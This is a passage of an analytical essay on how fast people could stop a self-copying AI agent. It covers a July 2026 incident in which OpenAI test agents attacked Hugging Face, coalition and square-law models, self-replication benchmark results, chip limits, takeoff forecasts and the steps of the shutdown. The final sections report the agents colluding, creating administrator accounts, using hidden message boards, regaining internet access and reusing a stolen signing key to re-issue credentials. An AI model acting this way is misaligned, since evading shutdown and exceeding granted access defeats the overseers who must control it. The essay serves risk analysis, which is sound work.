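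Even a mandatory version would have missed most of the July attack, because nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center were reporting informally to the White House.

Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10 to ask for a fuller account, and said Congress should hold hearings. OpenAI took three weeks to answer. Greg Casar, who had led the effort, told the company in a follow-up letter (2026) that its answer was insufficient and that it had not released the logs he had asked for. He had no power of his own to make OpenAI release them.

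On August 24, 2026, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena requiring OpenAI to produce documents about the attack. This seems to have been the first legally binding demand on the company, and it came 34 days after the disclosure. It did not restrict what OpenAI could train or test.

OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. But Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay was short. On September 1, six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, though at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that Anthropic released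 updated models at about the same time, and that both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic released another pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

Some people have tried to stop development altogether. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause work on advanced systems. It has not become law. By November, according to Reason magazine, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which he hoped to pursue in the next Congress. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own leaders. The suit places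 no limits on the developers unless the nonprofits win.

The European Union has more legal power over the companies than most of these actors, but has been slow to use it. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act on August 2. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that by mid-October the office had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. On December 6, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. But the law exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

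### Old powers and new laws

Neither side of the argument has proved entirely right over these months. After the attack, officials from both American parties demanded answers within two weeks, but no government action has yet obliged a company to slow down or to change how it tests its agents. Leaders also show little sign of fearing for their own lives. Most of the letters treat the attack as a security failure at one company, which suggests that the writers were more worried about the next break-in than about a takeover.

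Four months is a very long agreement time. The hypothetical upstart with a ten-week window would have overtaken everyone else before the EU's requests became public. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attack was over by the time politicians heard of it, and people would presumably act faster if an agent were still at large. Hugging Face locked the agents out without waiting for Congress. The slow political response is better evidence of how well people will have prepared for the next agent than of how fast they would fight it.

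The legal measures with any force all relied on powers that existed before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Alabama's attorney general already had the authority to issue subpoenas, and the EU had passed its AI Act years earlier. The clearest case came before the disclosure, when Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials could restrict the models without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

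This supports the argument for preparing but suggests that preparation has to fit the danger. Officials used export controls because of what the models could do, and the White House wrote its framework for models about to go on sale. In July the agents were running in a company's own tests, where the framework does not apply and the EU's law may not.

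## How copying changes a contest decided by numbers

Forager bands could beat a man stronger than any of their members because they outnumbered him. An AI agent that can copy itself may not stay outnumbered for long, and it could add copies during the months people take to agree on a response. How much the copies would help depends on how much numbers matter in such a contest and how many copies the agent could keep running.

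### How quarrels turn into alliances

A band's numbers only count if its members back each other. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) presents a computer model of how apes or early humans might have come to do so. Two members of a group occasionally quarrel, and each of the others notices with a fixed probability, called the group's awareness. Those who notice may join in, depending on affinity, a number for how much one member likes or dislikes another. All affinities start at zero, and in the standard version a member has a 5 percent chance of helping someone he feels neutral about. After a fight, affinity rises between members who won together and falls between those who fought on opposite sides, and all affinities slowly fade over time.

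Alliances form suddenly in the model, even though no individual plans anything or considers which side is likely to win. A small increase in group size or awareness can take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always support each other. Slower forgetting has the same effect, because shared victories then accumulate faster than members forget them.

Members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting ability, but they may do far better than members of another. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, a single alliance of the whole group formed only when newcomers inherited the friendships of a parent or role model. A large alliance then wins more fights, so its members have more children or imitators, who join it too. Within several generations it can include everyone. In some runs, the alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained,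 but fell apart after it took in the whole group, because its members had only each other left to fight.

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, get a similar jump from gossip. They model the 15 men of a band of 30. Each man's score combines his drive to dominate with his resentment of being dominated, and peaks when he is 25. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well people can organize through language. While that factor is below about 0.15, the strongest man outranks every possible coalition. At about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 men starts to outrank him, although an exceptionally strong man can still take over in his prime. Above about 0.35, these takeovers stop. With the standard settings, no smaller coalition ever rules during the transition.

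In a group this small, the tipping point comes roughly where

gossip factor = strongest man's score / everyone's combined score

If one man has a tenth of the group's total strength, the others can outrank him once talking lets them use a tenth of it. When Calmettes and Weiss added shirkers to their simulation, men who join a coalition but don't do their share of the fighting, the tipping point rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. But the simulated men could keep regrouping until they found a combination in which almost nobody shirked, while a real band has to make do with the members it has.

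It is less clear whether bigger groups are better at leveling. In the 2008 model they are, because members have more quarrels to join. Calmettes and Weiss assume that gossip takes time and works less well in coalitions of more than about 150 people. If its effectiveness falls steeply enough past that size, a population of 1,500 splits into about ten equally powerful coalitions. Lin and Schank (2022), in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, simulated groups without alliances, in which aggressive "hawks" fight over food and peaceful "doves" share it or give way. When groups split on reaching 12 to 20 members, only 10 to 12 percent of the population were hawks, compared with the half that standard theory predicts. The proportion of hawks rose as groups got larger.

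All three are toy models. Gavrilets and colleagues say researchers still have to find out whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the tipping point. For people facing an AI agent, the limit on size is probably the most relevant result. Eight billion people can't organize by gossip, so they would have to combine their strength through governments and companies, which took months to do much about the July attack.

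### Twenty-four people against eight copies

For deciding who wins a fight, the 2008 model borrows a rule from military theory, the Lanchester-Osipov square law. The strength S of a coalition is

S = s × n²

where n is the number of members and s their average fighting ability. One coalition beats another with probability

S₁ / (S₁ + S₂)

The number is squared because a side with twice as many fighters lands twice as many blows, while each of its fighters receives half as many.

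The following figures are only an illustration, because Gavrilets and colleagues did not apply this rule to machines. Suppose 24 people of strength 1 face one upstart of strength 10. The people's combined strength is 1 × 24², or 576, and they win with probability 576/586, about 98 percent. If the upstart copies itself until there are eight of it, their combined strength is 10 × 8², or 640, and the people's chance of winning falls to 576/1216, about 47 percent. Without copies, the upstart would need a strength of 576 to have an even chance.

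The result depends on the square. Calmettes and Weiss add up their members' strengths instead, and simple addition gives the people quite different odds:

| Upstarts of strength 10 | People's chance, square rule | People's chance, simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 71% |
| 4 | 78% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 23% |
| 16 | 18% | 13% |

The square rule is more favorable to the people in every row, because their only advantage is numbers. It also makes copying the quickest way for the upstart to catch up. The upstart would draw level in just under six weeks if it doubled its own strength every week, but in just under three if it doubled its number of copies instead.

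The rule assumes that everyone on one side can strike at everyone on the other. That was roughly true when a whole camp shot arrows at /Twi, but one man standing behind Padlu with a gun was enough to kill him, and ten more men would have made no difference. Breaking into a computer system may be similar, since one agent that finds a way in can be enough. Gavrilets and colleagues also suggest that the rule stopped applying when early states arose, because control of weapons, information and food came to matter more than the size of a coalition. An agent that controlled a power grid might likewise be dangerous even without copies of itself.

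Extra copies may also add much less than the square rule implies. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate on software tasks rose by only about the same amount with each doubling of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Under the square rule, 1,024 copies would be about a million times as strong as one.

### When a group of agents can grow by itself

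The example takes the eight copies for granted, but an agent would have to get them from somewhere and keep them running. Crawley and Tanaka model this the way ecologists model animal populations. A new member is any additional running system that can help to add more, so it may be a fresh copy or an agent that was already running and joined, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. The population also loses members when people shut them down or their budgets run out. It grows as long as

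κ × p > μ

Here p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt.

If the agents work separately, p doesn't depend on how many there are, so a population of ten and a population of ten thousand will both grow or both shrink. If they work together, p rises with their number, and there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

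In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts but needs 20 percent to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent. A group of 16 would shrink, but a group of more than about 463 would grow. A company that had tested only 16 might think it was safe. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They want companies to increase group sizes gradually and measure the results.

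The same formula suggests that slightly better policing could make a large difference. If people removed a quarter more agents in each period, the group would need to succeed 25 percent of the time, and the critical size would rise from about 463 to about 2,900. The increase is this large only because extra agents add so little in this example. If people remove agents faster than even constant success could replace them, no population is large enough to grow, which would give people something like the ceiling that protected forager bands.

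Crawley and Tanaka don't claim to know whether any real group of agents is near its critical size. They assume that chips and login details never run short, and that people catch the same fraction of agents however many there are. A large population might be easier to notice, or it might overwhelm defenders.

### What replication tests have found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines, including the weights and the software that runs them, without human supervision. In 2024 METR described the danger of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own.

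At first, researchers mostly tested the steps separately. RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) covers obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying in place. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The benchmark did not require it to do all of them in a row. In another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, an open model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

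In work published in May 2026, Air and colleagues required models to break into the target as well. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 percent of attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from 0 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4. A fairly small open-weight model also reached 33 percent. These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

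The 81 percent success rate is less alarming than it looks, partly because the targets were easy, each with a single weakness and nobody defending it. Opus 4.6 also had no access to its own weights, so it installed copies of a Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts. When copies of that Qwen model attacked further machines, the rate fell to 9 percent and then to 6 percent. If each success adds one copy, even at 19 percent the population would shrink if people removed a fifth of the copies in the time an attempt takes.

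An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, calls the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It treats the study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Neither shows an agent sustaining itself while it has to find resources and avoid detection. Later work by Air and colleagues adds a break-in and a chain of copies, but still doesn't test an agent against opposition. The results also go out of date quickly. Companies have released stronger models since May, and the large improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took less than a year.

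Some companies have nonetheless given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### What limits the number of copies

An agent needs its own weights to copy itself. The leading companies keep their models' weights on servers they control, and an agent that escaped without them would have to use an open-weight model or run extra sessions of the original model through someone's account, which the company could close. An open-weight model would be weaker but could still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a controlled test in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, in which one such model, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox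 browser for about $1,000 each.

The copies also need chips to run on. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. The supply of fast memory is the main constraint on making those chips, and delays in building data centers could bring them into use later. Chip supply therefore limits the number of copies, but the limit is very high. If the chips could run 30 million agents, an upstart that got hold of 1 percent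 of that capacity could run 300,000 copies.

An agent that copies itself has to compete with other users for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage is likely soon if trends continue, particularly for the long tasks that agents do, and that it will raise the price of using the best models. An agent would then have to earn or steal more money for each copy, or take over other people's machines, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. But a leading model probably needs more memory than a single powerful server has, so most hacked laptops would be useless to it. If it took over a rack of expensive chips instead, the customer paying for them would have good reason to investigate the slowdown.

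Every chip also has an owner who can switch it off, and most chips are in a few places. Bogaart and colleagues say that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. OpenAI was already running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they did not have to find their own hosts. Recruiting agents that are already running is probably the easiest way for an upstart to gain numbers quickly. It is also the easiest to reverse, if the host knows which agents have joined.

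### Whether the copies would act as one

Under the square rule, eight copies have a combined strength of 640 only if they fight on the same side. If each fought alone, they would be eight separate upstarts of strength 10, and the people would have a 98 percent chance of beating each one.

There is some reason to expect copies to stick together. In the 2008 model, the strongest alliances arose when newcomers inherited all of their parents' friendships, and a copy that starts with the original's weights and memories inherits about as much as anything could. The model's alliances also held together best against an outsider, which here would be people. In July, most of the agents already in contact joined the attack, though they had not built up trust through years of shared fights.

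But identical weights don't guarantee a common goal. Two copies that are each trying to win the same chess tournament are rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR's 2026 report on rogue deployments traces the motive for grabbing computing power to training that rewards models for aggressively solving the problem in front of them. An agent with that motive might take chips from another copy as readily as from a person. The July agents worked together partly because they faced the same imagined scorer. Agents with different tasks and a limited supply of chips might have had less to gain from working together.

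Copies also have to communicate. Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents can divide up a problem and share what they find, but note that this breaks down if passing on and checking results becomes a bottleneck. People might also intercept any message the copies send. Copies that think alike probably share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Members of a forager coalition differed more from each other, so a bully who had learned to frighten one hunter might still fail to frighten the next.

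### Copies on the people's side

People can run copies too, and they don't have to hide. They can buy chips openly and ask the owners of nearly all the others for help. If one copy of strength 10 joined the 24 people in the example, their combined strength would rise from 576 to 850, and their chance of beating eight hostile copies would rise from 47 to 57 percent. With eight copies of their own, they would have an 84 percent chance.

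People would also have to trust those copies. Their chance would drop to 55 percent if four of the eight changed sides during the fight, and to 18 percent if all eight did, much worse than if they had never had any AI help. Carlsmith described this danger with his hacker and security system. It is greatest when both sides run the same model, since whatever made the upstart turn on people may also be in the defenders. People could instead use a different company's model, or an older one that they have had longer to test. Each copy might be weaker, but they could make up for that with more copies. Under the square rule, defenders half as able as the upstart need only about 1.4 times as many copies to match it.

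For this to work, people other than the upstart's developer would need enough chips to run a serious defense. They probably have enough now. Epoch AI says the top labs don't use much of the world's AI computing power, but that this could change significantly within a few years. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic's is probably growing even faster than OpenAI's.

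## How much time a takeoff would leave

Chips limit how many copies an upstart can run, but the ability of each copy depends on the model. AI companies now use AI to develop their next models. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, takeoff could accelerate, leaving people less time to notice a bid for power and agree on a response.

### How AI could speed up its own development

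Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into steps. More capable AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort if there are enough chips to test the ideas. That makes AI more capable, and the cycle repeats.

However, AI may speed up only some of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a day's work takes 55 percent of a day, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that a large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in research speed, although some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

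Testing ideas also takes chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labor and chips matter about equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × chips)

A company that wants to discover better methods three times as fast on the same chips then needs nine times as much labor. Progress also comes from adding chips for training, which faster research doesn't speed up. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, which takes four to nine times the labor.

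Diminishing returns also slow a takeoff. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore guesses that if a company has already been going twice as fast for several months, AI must be multiplying its labor by about ten. By this she means the same staff having ten days for every calendar day, rather than ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way.

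Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the feedback from AI automating AI research could overcome the diminishing returns to that research. They measure the returns to software research with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress can keep speeding up without new chips if r is above one, but it slows down if r is below one.

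A simplified calculation, with numbers that are not theirs, shows how much depends on r. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it. Then

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes three months, the rest go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 months | 13 years |
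| 1 | 3.0 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The improvement is smooth in every row, but when r is 2, all ten doublings take less than a year, and the tenth takes only four days. A gradual takeoff can therefore finish before a parliament completes its hearings.

The four-day doubling is probably unrealistic. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, and Eth and Davidson discuss training time as a possible bottleneck. Some methods also help only in very large runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never get to use the best ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a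 run 100,000 times larger. He thinks this effect would slow a takeoff only a little, but his answer depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

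The public estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It measures how quickly one company's models get better at well-specified tasks. A model could score higher without getting better at evading people or keeping stolen chips.

Outsiders can't check the share that METR attributes to AI. Anthropic let METR see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) He notes that someone looking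 only at public models could still argue for that interpretation.

Davidson concludes that the strongest version of the chip bottleneck argument must be wrong, because progress still doubled when labor grew much faster and the supply of chips grew at its usual rate. But he thinks chips could become a bottleneck later, and he is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over all the research. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he doesn't think people can handle.

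### A steep drop in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic and are harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a huge body of data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

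*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the 13 models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

AI research done by AI might explain the drop, but so might a backlog of human research. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The drop would then be a one-time catch-up, which would be a poor basis for extrapolation. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

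Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

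Two broader capability indices don't show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use a long output, which a test of single predictions would miss. For now, "seven times as fast" describes how quickly OpenAI's models got better at predicting OpenAI's code, not the speed of AI progress in general.

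### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's estimates to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the world five months ahead of that scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

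The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and depends on extrapolation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) favors a method that predicts when AI will replace a company's programmers from the multiple by which AI already speeds them up. The forecasters subtract one from that multiple and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. If programmers were three times as fast today and the remainder doubled every six months, they would be five times as fast after six months and nine times as fast after a year. The doubling may not stay steady. The group published the November update in a hurry and says it may contain modeling errors, though probably not large enough to change the conclusion.

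ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that shows how much one assumption can matter. A good researcher has to judge whether a result from a small experiment will carry over to a large model. AI can practice this, because someone eventually trains the large model and finds out. A researcher also has to judge whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures model, AI's research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the checkable kind of judgment and cuts it to half a standard deviation for the other.

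That change moves the date when AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Neither model establishes that people could no longer stop an agent after that point. If they couldn't, and they recognized an agent's bid for dominance in December 2026, they would have about six months to stop it at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one.

Some evidence supports the slower rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these results show what models can do now, and the two forecasts differ over how fast models will improve.

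### How quickly an assessment goes stale

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months it has therefore grown by a factor of

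2^(t / 3.6)

This comes to about 5 percent in a week, 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year.

At this rate, any assessment of AI goes out of date while people are still discussing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time for one evaluation at no less than one to two weeks, during which the horizon would grow by 5 to 9 percent. OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first observations of its agents communicating to discovering what they had done, and in that time the horizon would grow by around 40 percent. If a government had commissioned a study of the best models when OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, the models studied would have less than half the horizon of the best models by early December.

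Measurements of AI capability also become less reliable as models improve. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. By November it had added harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case. A 10 percent error would change a year's growth from tenfold to somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

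The same proportional increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

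Horizons on real work are also much shorter. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and the people METR times are new to the problem, as a freelancer would be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them about a year and a half behind the extrapolation. Naam says the gap is growing, so the delay may be longer.

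None of these horizons measures power. METR (2026) explained in a January note that doubling the horizon doesn't even double how much work people can automate. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each failure takes more work to fix. Power also depends on what an agent can access, how many copies it can run and who resists. An agent with ten times the horizon could be far more dangerous if it had lacked only the ability to carry out long plans, but hardly more dangerous if it still couldn't access its own weights. Its opponents' models would also be improving. The 3.6 months therefore can't be used as the upstart's doubling time in the formula for the window, but they do show how soon people would need to repeat any test they rely on.

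### Whether useful help would come first

Fast progress might also help the defenders, as the philosopher Will MacAskill argued in 2025 in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks sudden leaps in ability now look unlikely. AI might still go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but during that time people would have capable systems to help with alignment and defense.

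The formula for the window can include such help. Suppose the upstart's strength S doubles every d months, and the strength C of everyone else doubles every D months. The window is then

W = log₂(C / S) / (1/d − 1/D)

An agent that starts with a thousandth of everyone else's strength and doubles it every three months needs about 30 months to catch up if the others stand still. It needs about 60 months if the others double theirs every six months, and it never catches up if they double as fast as it does. If AI research made both sides grow twice as fast, the 60 months would shrink to 30. People would have more time only if AI sped up their side's growth by a larger proportion than the agent's.

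MIRI responds that its argument never needed a leap in AI capability, as Harms told Collier. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI's help with alignment would be good enough. In their book, they argue that any AI able to solve alignment would be too powerful to trust.

This objection seems too strong for some kinds of help. People can use AI to read agents' logs or find holes in a company's security without trusting it to solve alignment, since they can check much of what it finds. The objection applies better to handing over the hardest research. If AI's judgment on hard-to-check questions improves slowly, takeoff may come later, as in ronbodkin's model. But AI would also be slow to become useful for the parts of alignment that depend on that judgment.

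Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2022, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, which would leave up to about four years. MacAskill's period of help could fit into either span, but on Christiano's timeline the companies would have to start using it almost at once. Governments took more than four months after July just to ask questions and weigh the answers.

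### Forecasts that reach mid-century

A larger panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about AI that beats most professionals. The system must outperform a human at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

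The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians of 80 and 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, though this is only a rough way to combine them.

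The panel answered six months before METR's reports, and one of its short-term forecasts already looked too cautious. The median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. The forecast of 2050 could still be right, because benchmark tasks are the kind of work at which AI improves fastest.

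An agent doesn't have to outperform the best accountants and translators before it can break into data centers. AI could be extremely good at hacking and AI research for many years before it is better than people at everything else, so the panel and the AI Futures Project may disagree less than their dates suggest. In that case, the window for stopping an agent would depend on those narrower abilities and could close decades before the panel's date. If instead no agent could gain a decisive strategic advantage until AI met the panel's standard, people who recognized a bid for dominance today would have more than twenty years to stop it on the median forecast, enough for even a four-year debate in Congress.

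## What people could shut down, and how quickly

In a forager band, the same people noticed a bully, decided to stop him, and shot the arrows. With an AI agent, an engineer at one company might notice the problem, a government might have to decide what to do, and a cloud provider in another country might own the machines. How quickly people can shut an agent down therefore depends a good deal on where it is running.

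### On the developer's own machines

An agent that runs on its developer's computers is the easiest to stop. Without permission from outside the company, staff can end the run, cancel the passwords and digital keys the agent uses, and lock away the weights so that nobody can start new copies. As a last resort, the data center's operator can disconnect it or power it down, although backup batteries and generators would keep the machines running for a while if someone cut only the grid supply. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a strong model runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one of them would not stop it.

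OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows how long a shutdown took in July. After the alert on July 19, staff stopped the running tests. In the first hours of July 20, they ended six programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. By July 23, staff had reported every job on that family of models as shut down. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 staff found and shut down another version, which had been getting little use. The first day's work probably removed most of the danger, but OpenAI needed ten days to find everything, even with full authority over these systems.

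An earlier cleanup had failed because OpenAI removed the agents' access but then let agents run again. On July 6, OpenAI brought back a rebuilt version of Artifactory, the software-storage service that agents had been using to reach the internet. Agents were back on the internet in less than two days and had a new message board in less than three.

Agents can also leave tools behind for other agents. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had stored, along with the code for using it. The key let them issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time, so canceling any one credential would not have kept them out.

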